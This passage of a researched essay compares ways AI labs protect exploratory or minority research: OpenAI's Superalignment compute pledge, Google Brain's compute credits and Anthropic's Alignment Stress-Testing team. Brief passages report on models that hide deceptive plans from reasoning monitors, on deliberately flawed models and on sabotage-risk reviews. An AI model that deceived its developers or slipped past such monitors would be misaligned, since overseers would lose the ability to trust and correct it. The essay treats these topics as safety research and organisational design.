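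The study doesn't establish how much slack a lab should have. Its curve comes from two multinationals and may peak elsewhere for a research team, and managers may misjudge how much they could lose. The companies may also have rewarded innovative departments with more slack. But the proposed mechanism suggests that how a lab runs an exploratory budget matters as well as the budget's size. LDRD projects face peer review and normally end within 36 months, which supplies some of the discipline that idle resources lack. Labs can also easily reuse Nohria and Gulati's survey question. If every team says that losing a tenth of its time would be a disaster, nobody is using the free time on offer.

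### OpenAI's 20 percent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to spend 20 percent of its secured compute over four years on aligning superintelligence. The pledge looked like a protected budget for safety research, though strictly read it committed the compute to the problem rather than to the Superalignment team. The company called that team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

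A source quoted by Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* said nobody told the team how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent each year, or very little until the last year.

It was also a share of a fixed stock. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of compute a year and doubles its supply every year. A promise of 20 units a year is 20 percent of the total in the first year but 2.5 percent in the fourth. If the promise means five units a year, the share falls from 5 percent to 0.6 percent over the same period. LDRD avoids this problem because its rate applies to each year's costs.

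OpenAI reassessed the team's compute budget every quarter, and the team never got close to the amount it was promised. Between those reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

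The team also depended heavily on Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who led it with Jan Leike. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after this, although another said they had existed from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's share. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it and reassigned the remaining staff.

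The pledge lacked most of the protection that LDRD has:

| Feature | LDRD | Superalignment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | A percentage of each year's costs, which the government publishes | 20 percent of a fixed stock, with no public schedule or method of counting |
| Separate decision-maker | The laboratory, instead of the sponsors who pay | Senior executives, who could refuse requests |
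| Long term | Normally up to 36 months for a project | Four years in the announcement, but a new budget every quarter |
| Rule against reclaiming | The money may not replace funding for other programs | None announced |

This account of events inside OpenAI relies on anonymous sources, and the company did not respond when Kahn asked for comment. The sources could not say what the leaders were thinking when they turned requests down.

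After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a different approach to safety research. Kahn summarizes it as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. OpenAI moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. Holmes saw a possible case for this in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. A separate team can produce methods that nobody else uses. Google DeepMind's safety team has also moved closer to the people who build its main models. After a merger, however, outsiders and perhaps the researchers themselves can no longer tell how much compute the original agenda receives.

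The pledge also became broader. In 2024 members of the US Senate asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge. NDTV reported that the company promised to keep devoting 20 percent of its compute to safety research over several years. Altman wrote that the compute was for "safety efforts across the entire company." Under that description, tests of a current chatbot could count toward a promise about superintelligence. The original four years run until July 2027, so the company could also meet the target near the end of that period, long after the team meant to use the compute had gone.

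A stronger pledge would have promised a percentage of each month's chip time and put someone outside the main research program in charge of dividing it. It would also have needed a way to make up for missed allocations. Congress lets the National Energy Technology Laboratory keep its LDRD money in a special account that does not expire at the end of the year. Chip time can't be saved this way, because an hour that goes to another team is gone. The company would have to give the safety researchers an equal amount later, and say in advance who would receive that time if it closed their team.

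## Compute credits held by individual researchers

OpenAI's pledge set compute aside for a problem but left executives in control of the chips. Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI labs until 2023, gave each researcher compute credits, which entitled them to use chips. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, who have both left Google, described the system in *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Star. Researchers spent their credits in an internal market, where the price of chips rose and fell with demand.

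Suppose a lab gives 100 researchers ten credits each per week and puts 1,000 chips on the market. If everyone spends all their credits, a week on one chip costs one credit, and each person gets ten chips. If half the researchers are writing papers one week and buy nothing, the price falls to half a credit and the others get 20 chips each. The chips go to people who can use them that week, and no manager has to decide whose work deserves more.

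Researchers at Brain also pooled their credits. According to Goldie, some ran jobs on their teammates' credits while the teammates were asleep or on vacation. If each person in a group of ten is away one week in ten, then on average one person's credits are idle each week. A colleague who borrows them can double the size of an experiment.

### Small projects without permission

A researcher who already holds credits doesn't need a leader's approval to spend them on small work. Members of Shah's team at Google DeepMind have to convince him first, but at Brain, someone whose idea the whole lab considered hopeless could still spend credits on a few chips to test it. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, this researcher would be the project's only reviewer. Credits may also save some ideas that researchers would otherwise drop because they expect their leader to dislike them, since they can get a first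 result before telling the leader.

But credits cover only compute, and leaders still influence hiring and promotion. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay by a former Brain researcher, describes how Google for some time linked researchers' promotions to recognition of their work outside the company. This rule may have helped because it gave researchers a reason to impress other scientists as well as their managers.

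The essay attributes Brain's breakthroughs in large part to its bottom-up culture. These included the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Brain also supported work far from Google's business, such as weather modeling, music and the author's own subject, machine learning for smell. This variety is weak evidence that the credits caused it, because Google had to hire a team to study smell, which no researcher could do with chip credits, and the author suspects that prestige was part of the motive.

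### The price of a large job

David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI before moving to Google, where he co-led Brain and led the company's work on large language models for about a year. In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he said that running a giant job at Google required convincing "19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work".

If each of 19 colleagues agrees independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 percent. Each would have to agree with probability of about 0.96 for that chance to reach 50 percent.

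The organizer of a large job has a better chance if they can approach the whole lab. In the lab of 100 researchers, any 19 of the other 99 would be enough. If each agrees to stop other work for the job with probability 0.2, the organizer has about a 62 percent chance of finding enough people, but this falls below 1 percent if the probability is 0.1.

Individual credits favor minority agendas that can progress in small steps, but do little for an agenda whose first convincing test needs a fifth of the lab's chips. This is Kitcher's critical-mass problem, and Luan thinks a research leader should solve it. He described the job as getting people to "coalesce around a small number of really good ideas", shifting resources toward whatever works and closing down some of what doesn't. He said that nobody at Google was doing this while he was there.

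### Whether credits cost Google GPT-3

Luan blames the credit market for Google's failure to build GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI trained in 2020. Google had invented the transformer and had plenty of compute. One of its researchers, Noam Shazeer, was already talking about a model with a trillion parameters, the values adjusted during training. Luan believes Google would have won if a leader had given Shazeer half of the company's tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs.

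Luan was working at OpenAI while it trained GPT-3 and saw Google Brain's market for compute credits from the inside only afterward, so he is inferring how that market held Google back during the GPT-3 years.

Records of training runs from that period are a better test. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) gives the number of chips, the duration and the total arithmetic for four large Google models and GPT-3. Its figures imply these comparisons:

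| Model | Developer | When it ran | Chips | Days | Computation as a share of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Google | September 2019 | 512 | 20 | 13% |
| Meena | Google | December 2019 | 1,024 | 30 | 36% |
| GShard-600B | Google | April 2020 | 1,024 | 3.1 | 4% |
| Switch Transformer | Google | October 2020 | 1,024 | 27 | 26% |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 10,000 | 14.8 | 100% |

In 2019, a team at Google got 1,024 chips for a month to train Meena, a chatbot. At the same speed, those chips would have taken 84 days to do the arithmetic needed to train GPT-3. That is long but conceivable, so the credit market did not make very large runs impossible. The team may instead have obtained its chips outside the market, in which case Google already had another way to allocate them.

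The table also partly supports Luan. The four Google runs together used 79 percent as much computation as GPT-3. Google was using computation on roughly the same scale as OpenAI, but it divided that computation among a chatbot, a general-purpose text model and two experiments with models that run only a small part of their network at a time. These figures cover only the final training runs, and counting the earlier failed attempts and smaller trials could change the comparison.

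Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, gave a different explanation in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025). He said the company didn't take the transformer as seriously as it should have, underinvested in scaling up compute, and was "too scared" to release chatbots because they say dumb things. That fear better explains why Google didn't release a chatbot than why it didn't train a larger model. Underinvestment, however, competes with Luan's explanation, because a company whose leaders doubt the value of scaling won't give Shazeer half its chips under any allocation system. Luan himself says that the field changed in 2017 and that most labs didn't notice.

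DeepMind, Google's other lab, is a rough comparison. It was more top-down than Brain, and it did not build a model like GPT-3 first either. Central control was evidently not enough without a leader convinced that a giant language model was worth the chips.

In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a February 2026 interview, Jeff Dean, then Google's chief AI scientist, heard a summary of Luan's diagnosis and said he would "somewhat agree" with it. He recalled writing a one-page memo that called it stupid to fragment the company's resources. But the memo was about several teams in Brain, the rest of Google Research and DeepMind that were building similar models separately, which divided the best people as well as the chips. Abolishing individual credits inside Brain would not have merged those teams. The memo led to Gemini, the single model that Google then concentrated on.

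The credit market probably made a giant training run slower to organize and let Brain's efforts stay scattered for longer. The evidence doesn't support calling it the main reason OpenAI did such a run first.

### Compute for individuals after the merger

Google merged its Brain and DeepMind labs in April 2023. Dai told Bloomberg that the company still has a pool of computing power for individual researchers, but that supply is tight when it is training a large model. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one such training run, and some people abandoned their work.

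Holding credits would not prevent this, as the invented lab shows. If managers take 700 of the 1,000 chips for a large run, everyone still has ten credits, but a chip now takes 3.3 credits, so each researcher gets three chips instead of ten, a 70 percent loss of compute. The Superalignment pledge had a similar weakness.

Dai said researchers who want more than their share of compute now often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders find those requests easier to justify. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and now studies the inner workings of AI models at the startup Goodfire, said researchers at top labs who join the main training run can expect compute and promotion, while those who don't may get no chips. The former Brain researcher behind Modern Descartes had predicted that Google would push its researchers toward language models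 "first with the carrot, and then the stick".

Some researchers left to pursue their ideas elsewhere. Dai noticed in 2025 that Gemini couldn't tell who was winning a board game from photographs of the board. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem, so he founded a company to do it. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had helped build Gemini, left in 2024 because he thought reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was the next frontier and wasn't sure Google would pursue it. Reinforcement learning has since become central to the leading models, so at least one of the ideas that researchers left to pursue was a good one.

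Goldie's departure suggests that researchers can get compute by bargaining as well as by having a good project. Google offered her more compute to stay. She said the amount was comparable to what her startup later obtained after raising $335 million. A company makes such offers only to people it is afraid to lose, so this is a poor way to protect unpopular ideas.

Most of the people who gave these accounts now run startups and benefit from telling potential recruits that researchers are freer outside Google. Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute to its most important priorities, which balances the needs of customers and users with long-term research. This reply is compatible with the complaints, because a company can direct chips to its priorities efficiently and still leave almost nothing for work that its leaders consider unimportant.

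The merger is also only one possible cause. Meaningful experiments used to need a small model, but many now need a large one, so the same allocation would support less research even if Brain's market had survived. Google's paying customers want the chips too. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's frontier research gets first claim on computing capacity, even though this can limit cloud sales, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). That priority doesn't protect an individual researcher's share from the demands of others in the lab.

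Control has become more concentrated since the Bloomberg report. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who already oversaw Gemini, took over. Kavukcuoglu will have the final say on the lab's major decisions, according to 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting. Two people told Reuters that Brin has urged key AI staff to go all in on Gemini (*Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle*, 2026).

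Critics have also complained about central allocation. *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter from August 2026, lists poor compute allocation among the reasons its analysts think Google DeepMind had dropped out of the leading group of labs. This is only their opinion, but critics have now blamed Google's compute allocation both when researchers held credits and when executives decided who got compute.

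### Combining credits with a central pool

A lab could combine the two systems by guaranteeing every researcher a minimum amount of compute and putting the remaining chips in a central pool for large projects. The lab can calculate how much this would delay a large run. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, a run that takes 84 days on all of a lab's chips takes about 93 days when the lab reserves 10 percent of them for individuals, and 105 days when it reserves 20 percent. Knowing the delay lets the lab debate whether the guarantee is worth it, though a leader in a close race may consider nine days too many.

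The lab should define the minimum allocation in chip time rather than credits, because a large run can greatly reduce how much chip time a credit buys. It also has to decide whether researchers may spend that minimum on the main agenda. If they may, and most of them favor that agenda, their demand will raise prices for everyone else.

The central pool has a precedent in Google's "central fleet" program for ordinary computing, which Google Cloud describes as an alternative to having each team order and manage its own machines. Sharing machines leaves fewer of them idle, and a lab could keep this benefit by lending out any unused part of a researcher's guaranteed minimum of machine time until the researcher wants it back.

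Another protection is to forbid managers from reclaiming credits mid-project. Under this rule, Google would have had to delay the 2024 training run until some projects finished, or use fewer chips for it. The guarantee should expire, perhaps after three months, so that leaders can plan large runs around it and researchers can't hold chips indefinitely for projects that have already failed.

Floating prices can interrupt a project just as a manager can, since a researcher may be unable to afford the last month. One possible remedy is to sell long-term quotas. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes a Google system in which users bid for bundles of computing resources for long-term use, and a simulated auction set uniform prices that balanced supply and demand. A researcher who bought a three-month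 quota this way would know at the start that the project could finish. The system handled general computing, so the paper does not show how quotas would affect unpopular research.

A lab could also limit the size of jobs that researchers can start using only their credits. For larger jobs, a panel would decide whether to add chips from the central pool, ideally based on a small first result. Nobody would then have to persuade 19 colleagues to stop work, and one popular project couldn't absorb most of the individual pool. This resembles the earlier arrangement of small pilots followed by a second review.

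Some effects appear only in large models, so if the credit limit is too low for a minority project to reach that scale, the project will look like a failure whatever its merits. If researchers must apply for all their credits, as OpenAI has required, the design loses its main advantage, because somebody can then refuse even a small project.

Managers might find it harder to take compute from a physically separate cluster than from a percentage of a shared one. Google has a similar arrangement for outsiders, the *TPU Research Cloud*, which gives accepted researchers free access to a cluster of more than 1,000 TPU devices and expects them to publish their results. An internal version would need no selection committee for small jobs, and researchers would notice at once if managers switched part of it to Gemini.

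### What AI research agents change

AI agents can now run some experiments themselves, which could make small exploratory projects cheaper. Kavukcuoglu said on Google DeepMind's podcast in November 2026 that agents control part of the lab's compute and run experiments for the next Gemini model. According to *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026), the agents plan the experiments and evaluate the results. Google DeepMind has not said how much of its compute they control (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). The lab has also published no figures on whether agents make minority projects cheaper, and the work Kavukcuoglu described serves the main agenda.

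The effect probably depends on whether a team is shorter of people or of chips. Suppose a small project takes four weeks of a researcher's time and 100 chip-days, and agents cut the researcher's time to one week. Someone who receives 100 chip-days every four weeks now has time for four projects but chips for only one. If better planning cuts each project to 25 chip-days, all four can run.

Shah said his team was limited more by people than by compute. Agents could let such a team test more unusual ideas with the chips it already has, at least until compute becomes the tighter limit. In a lab already short of chips, agents running Gemini experiments add to the competition for them.

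Agents could also use up the spare credits that made borrowing easy in Brain's market. Goldie's colleagues could borrow credits because their teammates slept and took vacations. If every researcher has agents running experiments day and night, nobody will have idle credits to lend, and there will be no more quiet weeks when 50 researchers can use the chips of 100.

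## Internal red teams that test the organization's own research strategy

Some organizations set up an agenda red team, an internal group assigned to find out whether the organization's own research strategy fails. They do this because people who have built their careers on an agenda are badly placed to look for its weaknesses. The red team complements compute credits, which let a researcher test an idea that the rest of the lab doubts.

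An agenda red team tests a lab's reasons for expecting its methods to work. Most red teams at AI companies test models instead. For example, they search for prompts that make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, and developers respond by retraining the model or adding a filter.

Suppose a lab relies on a second AI to read its main model's written reasoning and flag signs of deception. A model red team might find that the main model gets a bad plan past this monitor in one test out of a hundred. Developers can often fix that kind of flaw without changing their research plans. An agenda red team would ask whether written reasoning will still be a reliable indicator of how more capable models behave, and might try to build a model for which it isn't. If written reasoning stops being informative, the lab may have to move people to a different line of research.

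### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

Anthropic announced its Alignment Stress-Testing team, three people led by Evan Hubinger, in January 2024. The team's mandate was to red-team Anthropic's alignment techniques and evaluations, and to show by experiment how its alignment strategies could fail. If Anthropic's plans won't work, the team is supposed to prove it so that the company can change course. Other staff run the routine tests that decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Hubinger's team examines whether those tests, and the company's commitments about how to respond to the results, are good enough.

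The same month, Anthropic published the team's first finding, that safety training can fail to remove deceptive behavior from a model that already has it.

The team appears to choose its own research projects within its mandate. Much of its work involves "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, much as biologists give a mouse a disease to study it. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) describes two uses for them. If the company believes it can show that an advanced model is safe, the team can use the flawed models to test whether the same reasoning would have led the company to call a dangerous model safe. If nobody can make a convincing argument for safety, the team can use the flawed models as evidence for pausing or taking another drastic step.

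If Anthropic's researchers keep adjusting their methods until they work on a particular flawed model, success on that model is no longer much evidence that the methods will work on others. The team therefore decides which flawed models the company's researchers may use to improve their methods, and it planned to hold back some of the more natural ones for later tests. This gives the team some control over how the company measures its own progress.

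Company policy determines what the team reviews. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The October 2024 version required the company to seek feedback from internal teams on its reports about each model's capabilities and safeguards. Hubinger's team took on this review, which he called a "second line of defense" behind the people who run the evaluations and build the safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, have to hear the team's criticism but can overrule it when they make the decision.

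Some of the team's work also goes to people above the chief executive. Hubinger told Filan, in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, that the team's report for the release of Claude 3 went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic designed the trust to eventually gain control of the board. By the December 2024 interview, the team had about eight members. It was also heavily involved in defining the policy's safety levels, where it asked whether the company had left out an important threat.

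Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts write a draft, and other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the feedback, make the decision, and then share all three with the board and the trust.

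So the board and the trust normally see the criticism only after executives have decided. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already create, the board and the trust must approve the report.

The new procedure requires "internal feedback" but doesn't name a team to provide it, so Anthropic could move the job from the stress-testing team to another group without breaking this part of its policy. The stress-testing team still had the job in 2026. METR (2026), an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received a draft of the team's review when it examined Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, lists the team among the reviewers who had access to passages missing from the public version.

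The policy requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there, and the trust must approve them. An employee can't be independent in this way, so Hubinger's team gives up that independence in return for inside knowledge. How freely a team can deliver bad news depends partly on who sets its budget and decides whether its members get promoted. Hubinger has publicly described where his team's reviews go, but not who makes those decisions.

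*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), says that the company's August 2026 Risk Report also included a review by Claude, its own AI. The trust could have requested an external review but did not. Claude's review did raise a real concern, that a company which knows how it will measure alignment may end up improving the measurements instead of alignment itself. Still, the report was about Claude models, and a reviewer that Anthropic trained may share Anthropic's blind spots, which is an extreme version of the problem with reviewers who agree with the leader.

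### What the team's work has changed

The best public evidence on the team's influence comes from a trial run of this review process. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act against its developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The stress-testing team and METR both reviewed the report and endorsed this conclusion, though each doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it.

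Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the report and working with the internal team and METR led them to substantially revise their account of how sabotage could happen. This work also supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models. They largely agreed with the reviews but did not accept every concern. This is fairly good evidence that critical review can change a safety team's work, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the internal team, from METR, or from writing the report.

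When the full report credits anyone with a specific change, it credits METR. According to Anthropic (2025), the training of Opus 4 had put some pressure on the model's written reasoning, which researchers read for signs of sabotage. That pressure probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there. Staff had misunderstood one another about the issue, which became clear only when METR asked questions. The company had moved away from the practice in newer models, and the work with METR sped up some of the changes. In this case an outsider exposed a misunderstanding that insiders had not cleared up, though one case can't show that outsiders generally find more.

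A lab that writes out the full argument for its strategy can see which steps lack evidence and which neglected research might supply it. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the people writing the case realized that an interpretability method they hadn't been prioritizing could make part of it much stronger. They also found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, though it affected two or three of the nine ways they thought sabotage might happen. The paper doesn't mention whether the interpretability method then received more people or compute.

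The team's experiments may also have helped other lines of research by giving them a test for their methods. Three months after the team's first finding, Anthropic published a simple interpretability technique that could detect when deceptive models of this kind, which safety training had failed to fix, were about to behave dangerously.

Outsiders know much more about the team's access than about its influence. There is no public case in which the team's work alone changed a decision to release a model, or moved money, staff or compute from one agenda to another. This may have happened privately, since a company that delays a model after a confidential review has little reason to announce it.

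The team has mostly agreed with the conclusions it has publicly reviewed, but how reassuring that is depends on how often it would catch a serious flaw. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a safety argument has such a flaw, and the reviewers never raise a false alarm. A clean review lowers that chance to about 2 percent if they would catch the flaw nine times out of ten, about 11 percent if they would catch it half the time, and about 18 percent if they would catch it one time in ten.

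A lab could estimate its red team's detection rate by planting errors in a draft and counting how many the team finds. Anthropic has tested its methods for auditing models in a similar way, using models with deliberate flaws. Mistakes that come to light later also provide evidence. thezvi points out that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet, and noticed the mistake only after events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Asking whether the company would notice such a mistake is close to the stress-testing team's job, though checking the setup of every evaluation is not.

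### Appointed critics and sincere ones

Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether a group decides better when someone has the job of disagreeing. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave small groups of business students a company's problems to analyze and asked them to recommend a strategy. The groups used one of three methods:

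- **Consensus:** everyone discussed the case freely until they agreed.
- **Devil's advocacy:** half of the group proposed a plan and listed its assumptions, the other half criticized them, and the group revised the plan until both halves could accept it.
- **Dialectical inquiry:** half of the group proposed a plan, the other half built a rival plan on opposing assumptions, and the two halves debated until they agreed on a recommendation.

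Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, which both build in conflict, produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy did. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of the group's decision. This drawback of the conflict methods would matter in a lab, where the same people may have to carry out the plan for years.

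Charles Schwenk's meta-analysis *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) pooled the results of many experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation that nobody challenged. The evidence on dialectical inquiry was inconclusive, so the advantage that Schweiger and colleagues found for it may not be reliable. An unchallenged recommendation is also a weak baseline for a lab where colleagues already argue with one another.

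Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups in which one person sincerely held a minority view with groups in which the experimenters asked someone to argue for that view. The other members either didn't know the devil's advocate's own opinion, knew it conflicted with the assigned position, or knew it matched. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of these devil's advocates, including the one who believed what they were arguing.

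In a companion study from the same year, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of further arguments for the view they already held. This might happen in a lab if a director hears the official objections and feels that the plan has survived a fair test, when the critic objected only because the role required it.

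Like the experiments on leader power, these were short laboratory tasks, so they are a weak guide to how a permanent red team would perform. Judges rated the answers without seeing whether a plan succeeded. Nobody's career depended on the critic's conclusions, and the critic didn't keep raising objections month after month. Over several years, colleagues might learn to trust a critic who has often been right or to ignore one who always objects, but the experiments were too short to show which is more likely.

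Hubinger's team combines assigned and sincere dissent. Its members are assigned their role, but at least its leader probably means what he argues, since he worked on theoretical alignment research before joining Anthropic and co-wrote a paper on the risks of learned optimization. The experiment by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers suggests that the official role could make even sincere objections less thought-provoking. But the role also gives the team time to run experiments and access to drafts, which an ordinary employee with the same doubts might not have.

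Even a sincere internal critic tends to accept much of the organization's outlook because, as discussed earlier, people who share that outlook are more likely to be hired. A lab could get broader criticism by recruiting people who reject its assumptions, but choosing critics for their opinions creates a different danger.

### Team B and GiveWell

In 1976 the CIA tried this approach on its estimates of Soviet military power. Members of the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had complained that the estimates were too optimistic. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, approved a competition between its own analysts, known as Team A, and three panels of outside experts, known as Team B. The most controversial panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet leaders' goals. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organizers had chosen members who took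 a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

The panel had some reasonable criticisms. It argued that the CIA's analysts paid too much attention to weapons and too little to Soviet intentions, and that they assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The agencies had also underestimated the growth of Soviet missile forces in earlier years.

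But the panel also made large errors, in the direction its members already favored. It predicted that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993). The panel found no evidence that the Soviets had a working system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. This reasoning makes a belief almost impossible to disprove, because finding a system and failing to find one both count as support for it.

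The Senate's intelligence committee later criticized the panel for representing only one part of the range of expert opinion. Pipes continued to defend the panel's work, and people still disagree about how much it affected that year's official estimate. A research lab should hold its critics to the standard they apply to everyone else. Historians can check the bomber forecast because it came with a number and a date. An agenda red team that predicts a method will fail should likewise state on which models and by when, so the lab can later compare the red team's record with that of the people it criticized.

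GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches which charities do the most good per dollar, has used red teaming more narrowly, asking staff to look for weaknesses in its analyses of programs it already recommended. It published corrections, including one about charities that hand out mosquito nets to prevent malaria. GiveWell had paid too little attention to people who would have gotten a net elsewhere. A net does much less good for someone who would have had one anyway, so its analysis made these programs look better than they were.

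GiveWell depends on donors' trust and risks losing some of it by publishing its own errors, so its account is more believable than most organizations' descriptions of themselves. The corrections show that the red team found real mistakes, but not how many it missed. GiveWell's red team also had an easier task than Team B, because researchers can use surveys to estimate how many people own nets, whereas Team B had to judge Soviet intentions, which it couldn't measure directly. Alignment research involves both kinds of question, because a red team can test a method on current models but not on much more capable ones.

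GiveWell's red teaming also stayed mostly within the organization's approach. Someone who corrects an estimate of how many lives a program saves still accepts that donors should compare charities by such estimates. Likewise, a lab's red team can correct many errors in the lab's experiments without asking whether the agenda behind them makes sense.

### From criticism to a funded alternative

GiveWell compares its options on a common scale, which most research labs lack. It measures each program against giving the same money to poor people as cash. Suppose it funds programs that do at least eight times as much good as cash, and it rates a program that gives out mosquito nets at ten times. If a red team finds that 30 percent of recipients would have had a net anyway, the rating falls to about seven. The program no longer qualifies, and the money can go to another program that GiveWell has already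 assessed.

An alignment lab has no such scale, so a successful criticism can lower everyone's confidence in the main agenda without moving any researchers to another. The lab may respond by patching the agenda, adding a caveat to its next report or hiring more people to work on the weakness. These responses can all be sensible, but they leave resources with the main agenda.

Even a leader who fully accepts the criticism may keep every researcher where they are. In the earlier example of Kitcher's model, a lab has 20 researchers, and its leader gives agenda A a 40 percent chance of success and agenda B a 10 percent chance. Suppose everyone works on A, and a red team convinces the leader that A's chance is really 20 percent. A still looks twice as promising as B, so a leader who puts everyone on the more promising agenda moves nobody. The lab's chance of success is then about 20 percent, but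 it would be about 26 percent if the leader moved eight people to B.

Team B was unusual in having an alternative ready. Several members, including Pipes and the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze, belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending. They had a program to offer and people to argue for it after the exercise ended. Critics of a research agenda often have neither. The example is also a warning, because an organized alternative can benefit from criticism that turns out to be wrong.

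A lab could ask for a rival plan along with the criticism, as in dialectical inquiry. The red team, or a second group working from its findings, would describe what the lab should do if the main agenda fails, whom it would need and what the first experiment would be. Schwenk's results give no strong reason to think that a rival plan produces better decisions than criticism alone, but the plan would give leaders something specific to fund.

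The plan would still need resources, so before a review starts, the lab could reserve some compute and a few positions and write down which findings would release them. For example, if the red team builds a model that evades the lab's main monitoring method in at least half of a fixed set of tests, 5 percent of the lab's compute would go to approaches that don't depend on that method. Agreeing on the condition beforehand makes it harder for leaders to decide afterward that the result wasn't important. The lab could consider findings that meet none of the conditions when it routinely reassesses its projects.

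The red team shouldn't award this money itself. If its members could spend it on their own favorite agenda, they would gain from every flaw they reported, and other researchers would have good reason to distrust them. A separate panel could choose among competing proposals, perhaps with the any-one or champion rules discussed earlier. The red team should also keep its budget when it finds nothing, so that its survival doesn't depend on reporting alarming results.

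Anthropic's policy partly links internal criticism to resources, because the Responsible Scaling Officer both receives the internal feedback and oversees whether the policy has sufficient resources. But Anthropic describes this duty as carrying out the safety policy, and carrying out that policy doesn't require funding a research agenda that competes with the company's main one. A firmer arrangement would have executives answer each serious criticism in writing, state any resulting change in staff or compute, and send the answer to the board before the decision.

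Any of these rules can take effect too late to help much. If a lab has worked on a single agenda for years, it may have nobody who knows how to start on another, and a reserve of compute won't help until it hires someone who does. If the lab funded a few small pilot projects on other agendas from a protected exploratory budget, it would have people who could use the reserve as soon as it was released in response to the red team's findings.

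## Scheduled strategy reviews and rules for stopping

Criticism of an agenda changes little unless there is an occasion to reassign people and chips. A strategy review, which is a scheduled reassessment of all projects, can provide one. Leaders can use a review to enforce their priorities, by asking which projects best serve the current plan, or to reconsider them, by asking whether the plan is still worth following. A lab that asks only the first question may cancel projects every month without reconsidering its agenda.

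### Ranking 300 projects at OpenAI

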